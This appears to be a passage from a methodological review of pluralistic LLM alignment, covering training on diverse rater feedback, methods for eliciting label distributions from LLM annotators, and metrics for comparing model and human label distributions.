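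Other results were less favourable to the public model. According to the paper's text, human raters preferred Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, equivalent to it winning about 53% of comparisons, but the paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result. The public model's answers to opinion surveys were also 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give opinions more often. The public's principles about impartiality would lead it to do so, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that it was further from what people wanted.

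The bias result is evidence that public input can produce a more responsible model in one testable sense. It is weaker evidence for diversity, because the selection rule removed the principles that people disagreed about. A small team of experts who wrote the same principles would have produced the same model.

### Ali and colleagues' experiment

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether disagreement itself is useful. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 1,761 pairs of prompts and responses all related to gender and had an average of 3.1 raters each.

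An uncensored model wrote the responses and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The responses could be unpleasant, and raters often disagreed about them. On average across dimensions, all raters gave the same rating to only about 15% of the pairs.

Ali and colleagues combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to fine-tune seven uncensored models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new responses from 0 to 1. The last column gives the change in the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, averaged over the seven models.

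| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 | +0.1 |
| Average, rounded to a point on the scale | −0.229 | −0.3 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | −1.0 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 | −0.6 |
| Unanimous pairs only | −0.039 | −1.1 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. On average, it also did not reduce general knowledge, though individual models varied. Qwen3-14B, the largest, gained 2.5 points with all ratings, lost 3.6 with majority vote and lost 5.5 with unanimous pairs. The seven models' original scores ranged from 23.6% to 56.9%. Two started at about 24%, no better than guessing among four options, so a loss of knowledge would hardly have shown in their scores.

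MMLU doesn't measure whether the models remained useful in conversation. Ali and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models' responses for toxicity and emotional awareness but not for helpfulness. But training on toxicity ratings raised the emotional awareness score by 0.068, which is some evidence that the models hadn't simply become curt.

### Did keeping disagreement make the models safer?

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a safety signal and that majority voting suppresses it. Their result for averaging is a problem for this reading. Like majority voting, averaging leaves one label per pair and no record that anyone disagreed, yet it achieved about 85% of the improvement over majority vote that came from keeping every label. The remaining difference was small enough that they describe averaging and keeping every label as comparable.

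One likely reason is that averaging takes into account how strongly people feel. Suppose two people disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, giving ratings of 2, 2 and 5. The majority label is 2, but the average is 3, so the average partly reflects the minority's opinion. However, three neutral ratings would also average 3, so the average alone doesn't reveal whether anyone strongly agreed.

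Majority voting also works badly with three raters and five options. If the raters choose 1, 2 and 4, there is no majority. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was then just one person's rating. This would explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating throughout. Averaging uses all three ratings, so it produces a less noisy label, which would help even if all the disagreement were error.

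Another of their experiments suggests that intensity explains only part of the advantage of keeping every rating over taking a majority vote. With every rating kept, the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes/no scale by 0.198. The yes/no version discards intensity and neutral ratings, but it still beat majority vote on the full scale. Keeping every rating also supplies about three times as many training examples as keeping one per pair, so the experiment can't show whether the yes/no version benefited from the minority's answers or just from the extra examples.

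The result for unanimous pairs is the least informative, because any method would probably do badly with so little data. If about 15% of the pairs were unanimous, the model trained on them had roughly 260 pairs, compared with 5,475 ratings in the full set. Its toxicity reduction was a sixth as large.

These results are a good reason to stop using majority vote when three raters use a five-point scale, but much weaker evidence that minority perspectives made the models safer.

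### Whose feedback, and whose judgment

Ali and colleagues also trained models on feedback from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on feedback from women scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on feedback from men. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and 0.046 higher with feedback from White participants than from Black participants.

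So it matters who the raters are, as well as how diverse they are. If low toxicity were the only aim, the gender result would favour a panel of women over a mixed one. A developer who wants a mixed panel for another reason, such as fairness to the model's users, should state that reason rather than use the toxicity score to justify the choice.

The differences between the raters themselves are smaller than they sound. The paper reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.821. If women had a 50% chance of rating a response above some point on the scale, men would have about a 45% chance. Similarly, the "44% higher" ratings for emotional awareness from Black participants would raise a 50% chance to 59%.

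That last comparison makes the result for the trained models harder to interpret. Black participants were more likely than White participants to rate responses as emotionally aware, but GPT-4o-mini rated the models trained on Black participants' feedback as less emotionally aware. Perhaps more generous raters also approve of less emotionally aware responses, and the models learned to produce them. Or perhaps the models learned what Black participants value, and GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to that of White participants. Only Black judges could settle this, and the study had none rate the trained models' outputs, unless one or both of its two experts were Black.

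Those two experts assessed 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be 75% or 95%. The sample is also too small to show whether GPT-4o-mini agrees equally well with women and men, which matters when the claimed difference between the models trained on their feedback is 0.035. Testing that would take a larger human sample from each group.

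### Diverse raters need diverse responses

People can only express a preference for something they are offered, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) showed how restrictive this can be. The study surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, participants chose among responses written to reflect different values, for instance secular or traditional ones. Preferences varied widely within each country.

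The 21 LLMs that Zhang and colleagues tested gave English responses that were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression, and that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to the same request, usually none of them reflected traditional values. An annotator who wanted a traditional response would have to choose the least unsuitable of four secular ones, and a developer studying the choices couldn't tell that the annotator had wanted something else.

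The researchers tested the consequences using prompts from PRISM. When the responses were generated independently, fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing a chosen value barely more often than chance, even with responses from all 21 LLMs. When one LLM was told to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. This instruction also raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%.

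GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and also scored the finished models, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data but not whether people liked the result. The experiment is still a strong argument for fixing the responses before spending money on a more diverse panel.

Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate how opinion splits on them. PRISM doesn't allow this, and it is much smaller, with 27,172 comparisons.

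### Choosing the panel by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose whose preferences to train on by sortition, the lottery with quotas used to select citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM raters that matched US adults on seven traits, including religion and education. They trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the panel's preferences alone, counting each member equally. For comparison, they trained other models on the preferences of all the raters, either unweighted or weighted by each person's chance of being selected for the panel.

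They then ranked the models against 75 principles from the public constitution in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The panel's models came first under all six methods of combining the rankings, and the weighted models beat the unweighted ones. Since the panel used only about a tenth of PRISM's participants, more data can't explain its success.

Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. A panel therefore isn't more representative than the weighting on average, and its higher rank may come from a lucky draw or from some difference in how training proceeded. Drawing several panels would help to show which. PRISM's full, international set of raters is more diverse than a panel matched to one country, so a better fit between the panel's models and American principles would support matching raters to the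 intended population. A more diverse set of raters could make that match worse.

### An experiment that would isolate diversity

None of these studies changes the mix of raters while holding everything else constant. An experiment that did could start from Ali and colleagues' design, with responses generated to reflect varied values. Equal numbers of women and men would rate every pair on the same five-point scale. There would be enough raters to form three panels of equal size, one of women, one of men and one with half of each.

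The researchers would train one set of models on each panel's ratings, using the same pairs and the same number of ratings per pair. For the mixed panel, they would also train models on majority votes and on averages. To keep the number of training examples equal, they would repeat each combined label once for each rating it combines. If models trained on the full ratings then did better than models trained on the repeated averages, that would be evidence that the spread of opinion is useful in itself. Each condition would need several panels and several training runs, so that one unusual panel couldn't determine the result.

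It would help to include some prompts on which the groups agree. If a mixed panel improved the model just as much on these prompts as on controversial ones, the panel's diversity probably wouldn't be the reason. *MixDPO* (2026), which models how strongly people prefer one response to another, uses Anthropic's HH dataset as a similar control because the preferences in it are relatively uniform.

Women and men who hadn't taken part in the training would judge the finished models without knowing which model was which. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that anyone claiming pluralism must state "whose preferences define success", so the results should appear separately for each group of judges. The judges should rate helpfulness as well as toxicity, since a model can score low on toxicity by refusing every request. Factual accuracy needs a separate test, because *Unpacking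 Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites research in which people favoured responses that supported their views and were less sensitive to errors than advanced LLMs were.

This would be a large study. If toxicity scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.035 with 80% power would take about 1,150 independently rated responses per condition from each group of judges. Comparing the models on the same prompts would reduce that number, but adding more groups would raise the total quickly.

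If every group of judges scored the mixed panel's models halfway between those trained only on women's feedback and those trained only on men's, mixing would have averaged the two groups' standards. That might be fair, but it wouldn't make the model better by either standard. The case for diversity would be much stronger if women rated the mixed panel's models above the women-only models, and men rated them above the men-only models.

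## Getting a spread of answers from an LLM annotator

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, an LLM judged the finished models and gave each response a single verdict. LLM annotators usually give a single label too. An annotator that labels the six-to-four comment "offensive" matches the majority, but a researcher can't learn the split from that label. Several methods produce a distribution instead, and they can give very different results for the same model and text.

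### One comment, three methods

Suppose 60% of a population finds a comment offensive, and a researcher wants an LLM's estimate of that figure.

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the researcher tells it to answer only "offensive" or "inoffensive", the probabilities of those two answers form a distribution, such as 90% "offensive" and 10% "inoffensive". Some companies don't let users see these probabilities.

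The researcher can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. This is called repeated sampling, and the result depends on a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probability p(c) of each answer c to

p(c)^(1/T) / Σ p(k)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers k. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them:

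| Temperature | Chance that the model answers "offensive" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 96% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 75% |

At a temperature of 0.7, all ten out of ten answers would be "offensive" about 65% of the time. Lowering the share of "offensive" answers to 60% would take a temperature of about 5.4, and companies usually allow 2 at most. Temperature also can't change which answer is most likely, so if only 40% of the population found the comment offensive, no temperature would give the right figure.

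For one-word answers, repeated sampling is just a noisier way of measuring the token probabilities. It is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning can differ each time.

The third method is to ask the model for the distribution directly, for example, "What percentage of US adults would find this comment offensive?" Researchers call an answer such as "65%" a verbalized distribution.

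| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 90% | 30 points |
| Ten samples at temperature 0.7 | 100% (the most likely result) | 40 points |
| Verbalized distribution | 65% | 5 points |

These numbers are invented, but the ranking is typical.

### Stated percentages usually come closest

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these methods on opinion surveys. It used 100 questions that divide Americans, 100 that divide countries, and new ratings from 346 people of how likely they were to read various books. The models had to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or women. The paper also tested telling models to write 30 simulated answers in a row, starting, for example, "ABBBAAC".

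They scored each method by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones with no overlap:

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
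| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested | not tested |

Unadjusted token probabilities scored worse than giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group and would score 0.363. They put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Adjusting the temperature mostly fixed this for the two GPT models but hardly helped Llama.

The comparison is slightly biased against the 30 answers in a row, because sampling noise would give even a perfect model a distance of 0.115 with only 30 answers. But noise adds much less to the distance when the underlying estimate is already far off, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

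In a simpler test that required no knowledge of people, the researchers told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities were badly wrong even though the prompt gave the correct figure. They came much closer when asked to state percentages or generate sequences of 30 flips.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how the groups had answered. On the American survey and the books, their guesses scored 0.250 and GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204. The researchers didn't find this encouraging, since nobody would accept a survey based on guesses about other people's opinions.

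Earlier work relied heavily on token probabilities. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, used them for natural language inference and reported that larger models came closer to the human distribution but were still further from it than two groups of people were from each other. Some of that distance may come from using token probabilities rather than from what the models had learned about people.

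### Why the methods disagree

The percentages a model states for a group's answers need not match the token probabilities that determine its own answer when it is told to reply as a member of that group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, call the stated percentages the model's knowledge distribution and the token probabilities its behaviour distribution. They tested three open models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in 66 countries and regions about subjects such as religion and politics. On about 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model would pick.

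The stated percentages were closer to the survey overall because of how widely they spread the answers. Their top answers were about as accurate as the models' own picks. The paper measures spread by entropy, scaled so that 0 means one option gets everything and 1 means all options get equal shares. Averaged over six models and three sets of questions, including Meister and colleagues' books, entropy was 0.75 for people's answers, 0.85 for stated percentages (a little too even) and 0.32 for token probabilities (far too concentrated).

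A distribution that is too even can get a good score by accident. When the model OLMo stated percentages without being told which country to describe, Mongolia was its second-best match. OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options. A researcher should therefore always check how well an even split across the options would have scored.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the model's written estimate and its token probabilities. Suppose a model's written estimate is that 45% of people find a comment offensive, but its token probability for "offensive" is 90%. With a weight of 0.12 on the token probability, the average is 0.12 × 90 + 0.88 × 45, or about 50.4%, so "offensive" is the top answer in both the average and the token probabilities. In their tests, averaging raised the share of questions on which the top answers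 matched from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the distance to people's real answers from 0.288 to 0.338.

Averaging is a poor choice for most annotation projects, because a researcher who wants to know how people would label a text has no reason to move the estimate towards the model's own choice. It makes more sense for someone who plans to run the model as a simulated respondent and wants one distribution that describes both people's answers and the model's. Anyone who will use the model's single labels should test them directly, because good stated percentages don't guarantee good labels.

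### Whether reasoning helps

Annotation differs somewhat from answering opinion surveys. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on annotating hate speech, emotion in Reddit comments, and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared 60 setups, combining five model sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, three kinds of reasoning, two ways of getting a distribution of answers, and prompts with and without examples.

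Asking an LLM to state the percentage of people who would choose each label worked better than sampling its answer ten times in over 90% of matched comparisons, both for finding the texts people disagree about and for estimating how they split. It worked better in only 28% of comparisons for predicting the majority label.

The sampling prompt probably explains much of this, because it asked for the most likely human label. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a perfect model would answer "offensive" all ten times and appear to predict no disagreement. Asking the model to answer as a randomly chosen annotator would have been a fairer test of sampling.

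Two of the three kinds of reasoning used ordinary chat models trained on human feedback, which either answered immediately or wrote out some reasoning first (chain-of-thought). The third used models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, built on the same base models. Their developers trained them to reason at length using verifiable rewards, which are based on results a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

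The table covers 200 texts per dataset that strongly divided annotators. It gives the average difference between the stated share and the real one, averaged over the five model sizes, for prompts without examples:

| Texts | No reasoning | Chain-of-thought | R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
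| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Chain-of-thought did best on every row, and it also did better than R1 when the prompt included examples. Ni and colleagues conclude that training reasoning with verifiable rewards makes models worse at modelling disagreement. This is well supported when the comparison is with chain-of-thought, but much less clear when it is with no reasoning. The R1 models did better than no reasoning on four of the five rows above, though on only one of five when the prompt included examples. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped.

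To find out why R1 did worse, the researchers read 40 cases where the largest R1 model and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's reasoning considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly cause this. R1 came out in January 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

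None of the averages in the table is good. The researchers chose texts on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, so someone who answered "50%" every time would be at most 17 points off, which is better than every average in the table. The comparison is harsh because the models weren't told that these texts were contested, but recognising contested texts is a large part of what a researcher would want from them.

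### Examples that show disagreement

A prompt can include a few example texts or questions along with how people answered them. Meister and colleagues gave models the five most similar survey questions, each with the group's actual distribution of answers, which improved every model except GPT-3.5. Ni and colleagues used five examples, four that annotators had agreed on and one that they hadn't. The examples reduced the error on a random sample of hate speech in 80% of comparisons, but increased it on chatbot preferences in every comparison.

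One likely reason is the choice of examples. Five similar questions with the same group's answers give the model information about that group, while five general examples mostly show it what an answer should look like. So examples are worth trying, but a researcher needs some held-out human labels to check whether the examples helped.

Examples can also include explanations of their labels. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) finds that, in natural language inference, a few human labels can be enough to approximate the wider distribution when an LLM writes the explanations. This saves annotators from having to write their own.

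### Asking for several perspectives

In *Seeing All Sides*, Muscato and colleagues told models that a task was subjective and asked them to consider different points of view. For tweets about Brexit, for example, the prompt mentioned Muslim immigrants and people from other backgrounds. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three English datasets (hate speech, offensive language and abuse), one Arabic dataset (sexism) and one Italian dataset (irony). The models returned a single label, a list with one label per annotator, or a probability for each category.

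The best multi-perspective prompt beat the best ordinary prompt on all five datasets. A single "aggregated" label worked best in English, while the two "disaggregated" formats worked best in Arabic and Italian.

The names are misleading, because a single label can't be compared with a distribution, so the researchers converted the single labels using the models' token probabilities. In the English result, then, token probabilities beat stated ones, contrary to the other studies. This may be because small models are worse at stating percentages. Annotators also agreed unanimously on 86% of the abuse dataset and 69% of the Brexit tweets, so a concentrated distribution is usually right for those datasets. High agreement can't be the whole explanation, since token probabilities also did better on offensive language, where annotators agreed unanimously on only 42%.

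The Arabic and Italian results are weaker than they look. One of the paper's measures is cross-entropy, the soft loss used to train classifiers. Always answering "50%" gives a cross-entropy of 0.69 whatever the annotators said, assuming natural logarithms. The best Arabic score was 0.73 and the best Italian score was 0.78, both worse than that, while the best scores on the three English datasets ranged from 0.25 to 0.35. The Arabic model's top answer was right only 51% of the time. Perhaps the disaggregated formats did better in these languages because the models couldn't do the task and vague probabilities were penalized less than confident mistakes.

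The datasets differ in task and number of annotators as well as language, so the experiment can't show that language caused the difference. The paper also reports only the best of many configurations, which makes each method look better than it would for a researcher who had to choose a configuration in advance.

### When personas fail

In persona prompting, a researcher tells a model to answer as someone with particular traits, such as a 45-year-old woman from Ohio. The researcher can collect one label from each of many personas and count the labels, or ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each label.

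The first approach can easily turn a group's tendency into a rule for all its members. For example, the model described earlier was given only people's gender, and it output "offensive" for every woman and "not offensive" for every man.

Meister and colleagues found a milder version of this with books. When they told models to answer as Democrats, the simulated readers answered "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time. For real Democrats, the figures were 33% and 12%. The models exaggerated how much Democrats like to read. Showing the models real answers to similar questions greatly reduced the error.

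*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found too little variety in an LLM's answers. The researchers gave Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, personas based on the annotators of two datasets. On tweets about Brexit, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 among the human annotators, but 0.81 among the individual personas at temperature 0 and 0.58 at temperature 0.8. On abusive messages to chatbots, it was 0.65 among the humans, and 0.91 and 0.60 among the personas at the same two temperatures.

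A high temperature lowered agreement on the abusive messages to about the human level. But raising the temperature makes answers more random without making them more typical of the persona, so matching the amount of human disagreement this way doesn't show whether the right personas disagree.

Sarumi and colleagues checked this by comparing each persona's labels with each real annotator's. On the abuse data, seven of the eight annotators most resembled the same persona, a white British woman, and six of the eight personas were not the closest match for any annotator. On the Brexit tweets, the persona of a Muslim migrant man most resembled two annotators from the Western control group. The Brexit result may have arisen partly because at least one prompt asked whether a tweet expressed "hate towards Brexit", while the annotators had judged hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration.

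A better model might play these roles more convincingly, but a persona built from age, gender, race and education may still give it too little information to predict how a person will label a text. Orlikowski and colleagues found that these traits did little to help fine-tuned models predict a new annotator's labels.

### Panels of different models

If one model's answers vary too little, a researcher can ask several models and treat each as an annotator. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) did this for natural language inference in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, giving models the same instructions as the human annotators. They tried three sources of variety: different generation settings for one model, different model sizes from one family, and different models altogether.

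Panels of models could produce distributions similar to people's, but their patterns of disagreement were different. The models also wrote longer explanations than people did, and their style varied much less. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that LLMs are useful for generating diverse annotations but can't simply replace people where the real diversity of human judgment matters.

This isn't surprising, since five models are not a sample of any population. They differ in their training data and methods, and there is no particular reason those differences should match the ones that make people disagree. If the models split three to two on a comment, two of them may have misread it. The distributions need to be compared text by text, because a panel of models could disagree as often as people do but about different texts.

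### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Prompting relies on what a model has already learned about people, but fine-tuning on real distributions can teach it more. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 distributions showing how particular American groups answered them. They trained models to match each group's distribution when the prompt named the group. Their loss is equivalent to the soft loss for classifiers, but is applied to the probabilities of the answer tokens.

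They scored the models by Wasserstein distance, which penalises a prediction more if it is several steps away on an ordered scale. The first pair of columns covers new topics from the same survey organisation, and the second covers a survey by a different one:

| Model | New topics: best prompt | Fine-tuned | New survey: best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
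| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Noise floor from human samples | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by about a third or more in every case, though the best result was still about three times the noise floor. It also worked for groups missing from the training data. For age groups, which were not in the training set, fine-tuning closed about 45% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's original score and the noise floor, compared with 47% for groups in the training set.

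Suh and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned model was using the group's name or had just become better at predicting Americans in general. For education, its predictions got worse as the level named in the prompt moved further from the real one, as expected if it was using the name. The original model's predictions didn't follow this pattern.

A similar check was less encouraging in Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained models on answers to 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries, then tested them on other countries and other questions. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B on eight African countries that were not in the training data, where 1 is a perfect match:

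| Version | Familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before fine-tuning | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| Chat model, fine-tuned, wrong country named | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| Chat model, fine-tuned, right country named | 0.881 | 0.783 |
| Base model, before fine-tuning | 0.768 | 0.759 |

When the prompt named the wrong country, the model kept about three-quarters of its improvement on familiar questions and more than four-fifths on new ones, so most of what it had learned was how people in general spread their answers. On new questions, the base model, which hadn't been trained to chat, was already almost as good as the fine-tuned chat model. Fine-tuning therefore seems, for new questions, mainly to have undone the chat model's tendency to put too much weight on one option. Cao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers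 do, and they advise against using such models to simulate surveys yet.

The two studies used different measures, but the amount of training data probably explains some of the difference in how well fine-tuning carried over to new questions. SubPOP's training set has over twenty times as many questions, and Suh and colleagues found that accuracy was still improving slowly as they added more.

Annotation projects rarely have close to this much data. The surveys had hundreds or thousands of respondents per question, while annotation projects commonly have three to five raters per text. In the closest test, Ni and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small relative of BERT, to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label. On random samples, it had a lower average error than any of the prompted LLMs for hate speech and all three kinds of emotion, though not for chatbot preferences. Training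 it took thousands of texts, each labelled by several people. A team with that much data can often do better by training a small classifier than by prompting a large model. Without that data, the team will usually have to start with stated percentages.

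## Measuring how far model labels are from human labels

For each text, a researcher has two distributions: p, the share of people who chose each label, and q, the model's estimate of those shares. Researchers usually calculate how far apart p and q are for each text, then average the results. The choice of measure matters because a model can rank first on one measure and last on another.

### Accuracy against the majority

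The oldest measure is the share of texts on which the model's top label matches the people's:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[top label of pᵢ = top label of qᵢ]

Here N is the number of texts, and the bracket counts as 1 when the labels match and 0 when they don't. This measure suits a website that acts on one label per text. It ignores how people's labels split, so for the six-to-four comment, estimates of 51% and 99% "offensive" both count as correct, while 49% counts as wrong.

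Accuracy can also be high when a model misses most of what a researcher is looking for. For *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments, and told them to answer "no" if it was unclear whether a comment was hateful. The models labeled 1.85% of comments hateful, compared with 9.2% in the human reference. If both figures describe the same comments, the models found at most a fifth of the hateful ones, but their accuracy could still have been as high as 92.7%. The default answer for sarcasm was also "no", and the models often agreed with one another, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about zero. Reporting F1 for the rare label would reveal this kind of failure.

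Some studies measure agreement with one person instead of the majority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 LLMs with one held-out human coder at a time. In the studies with more reliable human coding, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the models are at fault, because if 60% of people find a comment offensive, no fixed answer can match a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time. The useful baseline is how often a second person would match the first.

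### Comparing whole distributions

Cross-entropy is the soft loss used to train classifiers:

−Σ_c p(c) log q(c)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's percentages match the human ones, but even then it is above zero if people disagree, so a dataset with more disagreement gives every model a worse score. Subtracting the lowest possible value leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_c p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)), which is zero for a perfect match.

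Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose one model estimates that 90% of people find the 60/40 comment offensive, and another estimates 30%. Both are 30 points off, and only the first gets the majority right, but it has the worse cross-entropy (0.98 against 0.87). If a model gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose, its cross-entropy is infinite. This happens easily when a researcher estimates q from ten sampled answers. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy from their competition after earlier work showed it could behave counterintuitively.

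Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|

For a yes/no label, this distance is the gap in percentage points, so both models above score 0.30. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) call 1 minus this distance "soft accuracy" and interpret it as the proportion of the human distribution that the model predicts correctly. The Manhattan distance in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition is the same sum without the factor of one half, so its scores are twice as large.

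Total variation works less well with few raters, when a wrong estimate can have the same expected distance as the true share. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it is linear in p, so its average over many random panels equals its value for the whole population, which is lowest when q equals the true share. The average squared difference between p and q also works, because sampling noise adds the same amount to every model's score. With three raters on each of several thousand texts, either measure can identify the better model when total variation might not.

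Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It is symmetric and always finite, but researchers report it in different forms. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses natural logarithms for some results, base 2 for others, and the square root (the Jensen-Shannon distance) for others still. If 60% of people find a comment offensive and a model estimates 90%, the score could be any of these:

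| Version | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, natural logarithm | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Divergence, base 2 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Distance, natural logarithm | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Distance, base 2 | 0.30 | 1 |

A score of 0.09 therefore means little without the base and the form.

Kurniawan and colleagues prove that the base-2 Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than total variation, so using the divergence can make a model look better than it is. If people split evenly between two labels and a model estimates that 20% choose the first, total variation is 0.30 but the divergence is only 0.07.

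The divergence also gives more weight to large errors. Suppose people split evenly on every text. One model is off by 10 percentage points on every text, while another matches people exactly on three-quarters of the texts and is off by 40 points on the rest. Total variation averages 0.10 for both models, but the base-2 divergence averages 0.007 for the first and 0.037 for the second. The divergence is therefore a reasonable choice if a few large errors would do more harm than many small ones.

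### Ratings on a scale

None of these measures accounts for the order of the labels. Suppose people rate a comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive), and the shares choosing each point are (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0). Two models correctly put 0.6 on point 1, but the first puts the remaining 0.4 on point 3 and the second puts it on point 5. These measures give both models the same score, even though point 5 is further than point 3 from the people's answer of 2.

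| Measure | 0.4 on point 3 | 0.4 on point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | Correct | Correct |
| Cross-entropy | Infinite | Infinite |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, base 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Only Wasserstein distance separates them. To correct the first model, 0.4 of the probability has to move one step (0.4 × 1), and to correct the second it has to move three (0.4 × 3). For a scale with K points, the formula is

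Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|,

where k runs from 1 to K − 1, and P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answers at or below point k. *AcuityBench* (2026) uses it to score LLMs on how urgently patients need care, where being three levels off is much worse than being one level off.

The maximum is K − 1, so scores from different scales aren't directly comparable, as Leonardelli and colleagues warn. The overall winner of their competition scored 0.746 on a six-point sarcasm scale and 1.200 on an eleven-point paraphrase scale. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.15 for sarcasm and 0.12 for paraphrase, so the paraphrase error was smaller relative to its scale.

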